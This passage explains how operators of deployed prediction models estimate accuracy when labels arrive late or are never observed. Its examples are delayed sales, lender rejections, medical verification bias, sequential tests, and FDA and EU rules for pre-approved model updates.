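In the example, recorded sales get a weight of 1/0.632 = 1.58. Of every 1,000 clicks, 937 have no recorded sale and 900 will never lead to one, so clicks without a recorded sale get a weight of 900/937 = 0.96. The weighted data then contain 100 sales and 900 non-sales, which match the eventual totals.

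To estimate these probabilities, the operator goes back to an earlier cut-off date. The outcomes of most clicks before that date are now known, so the operator can train two models using a record of which labels were still missing then. This assumes that delays have not changed. If the average delay rises from five days to seven, only 5.1% of five-day-old clicks show a sale, and the corrected estimate of the sale rate is 8.1% instead of 10%. The operator could then mistake a longer delay for a drop in sales. The correction also makes little difference when few labels are wrong at the cut-off.

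Newer methods deal with more complicated delays. *TWICE* (2026) addresses sales that can take a long time to arrive. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) adds refunds, which can cancel a sale after it has been recorded. The paper reports that the time a customer took to buy is related to refunds, so its method weights each sale by that delay.

### Applicants who never get a loan

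Waiting does not help when the decision prevents the label from appearing. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications and rejects the 300 it expects to default. Of the 700 borrowers it accepts, 665 repay, so the model's observed accuracy is 95%. The lender's records don't show how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. If 270 would have, the model's accuracy on all applicants is 93.5%. If only 120 would have, it is 78.5%.

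A lender sees whether applicants repay only if it approves them, a problem known as selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a credit model on approved applicants gives misleading estimates of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Retraining can make the problem permanent. If a lender stops accepting one group and then trains only on accepted applicants, it will never learn that the group has become safer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) examines repeated retraining in which each model's decisions determine who provides labels for the next.

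Lenders have long tried to infer the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, a practice called reject inference. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) mentions a 2020 self-learning version. But the inference relies on accepted applicants to represent rejected ones, and *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 test that found the necessary assumption holds only under narrow conditions. The problem is easier in cryptocurrency trading, that paper's own subject, because a trader can watch the market after rejecting a trade, while a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

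A more reliable approach is to accept a few applicants at random from those the model would reject. If the lender accepts 2% of them, each one stands for 50. In general, the estimated accuracy over N applicants is

Â = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ/πᵢ) 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where aᵢ is 1 if the lender observes applicant i's outcome and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability of observing it. With 10,000 would-be rejections, the lender would make 200 extra loans. If 80 of these borrowers defaulted, it could estimate the default rate among rejected applicants at 40%, give or take 7 points. The price is 80 bad loans. The formula fails for any group with πᵢ = 0, because no weight can make up for having no observations.

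The same problem occurs in medicine, where it is called verification bias, because doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients who already seem ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns heart attacks and related conditions, points out that the decision to test depends on clinical information the model never receives. Weights calculated from the model's inputs alone would then be wrong.

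Prati and de Faria use the model's own calibrated probabilities in place of missing labels. A case with a 70% chance of disease counts as 0.7 of a sick patient and 0.3 of a healthy one until its label arrives. On real data, this recovered the true recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision, specificity and F1. The bias depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are, so the estimate shares the main weakness of other label-free estimates, which is that concept drift can make it wrong without any visible sign.

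### Buying a few labels early

An operator can sometimes pay to get labels sooner. A second radiologist can read a scan, and a bank can phone a cardholder about a purchase. The cases must be a random sample, or the operator must know each case's chance of selection and weight the case accordingly. A fraud team that investigates only the highest-scoring transactions will learn about false alarms but not about the frauds the model missed.

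The number of labels needed depends mainly on the smallest drop in accuracy that matters. The table assumes a model that used to be 90% accurate, a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

| Accuracy now | Random cases to check |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,470 |

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend testing for a drop larger than a stated tolerance τ. If M₀ is the original performance and M₁ the current one, the two hypotheses are

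H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ and H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

This avoids alarms about trivial changes but needs more labels. With a tolerance of 2 points, detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 775 cases instead of 250. They also propose a simpler test of whether current performance meets a fixed minimum.

Checking the results every week and stopping at the first significant one would produce too many false alarms. A sequential test solves this. Suppose the operator accepts an error rate of up to 10% and wants to detect a rise to 20%. The score starts at 1. Each wrong prediction multiplies it by 0.20/0.10 = 2, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. The operator sounds an alarm if the score reaches 20.

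At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the operator checks it. An alarm takes roughly 70 cases at an error rate of 20%, about the same as the fixed-sample test, but nearly 800 at 15%. If the operator mainly needs to detect a 15% error rate, multipliers of 1.5 and 0.94 are better because they shorten the wait to about 250 cases.

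The score falls during long periods of good performance, which delays any later alarm. An operator could restart the score every quarter and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. For hospitals that track many measures and patient groups at once, Dolin and colleagues suggest related procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false.

If the outcome has not happened yet, the operator may have to use an early proxy. Dolin and colleagues give the example of using readmission to hospital within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome. The relation between the proxy and the real outcome can drift, so the operator should keep checking it as the final labels arrive.

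### Clinical monitoring and pre-approved changes

Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians often check performance by hand and only occasionally, and average performance across all patients can hide a decline in one group. A random audit of 250 cases would include only about 25 from a group that makes up a tenth of patients, too few to detect anything but a very large drop.

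Hospitals have had to react to shifts without waiting for a formal test. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis-alert model after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and spurious alerts increased, according to a 2021 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The hospital could see the surge in alerts immediately, but it would have needed diagnoses to find out if the model had begun to miss cases of sepsis.

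Dolin and colleagues argue against using continuously updating models in medicine. Such models need frequent labels, and regulators expect reproducible, auditable versions. Pre-approved changes are a compromise between continuous updates and a fixed model. Under a 2022 US law, the FDA can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Under guidance that the agency finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the initial assessment.

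Such a plan could set out the whole update cycle before deployment, including the number of new labelled cases, the tolerance, the statistical test and the conditions for restoring the old model. It would shorten the wait for approval, but each candidate model would still be delayed until its labels arrived.
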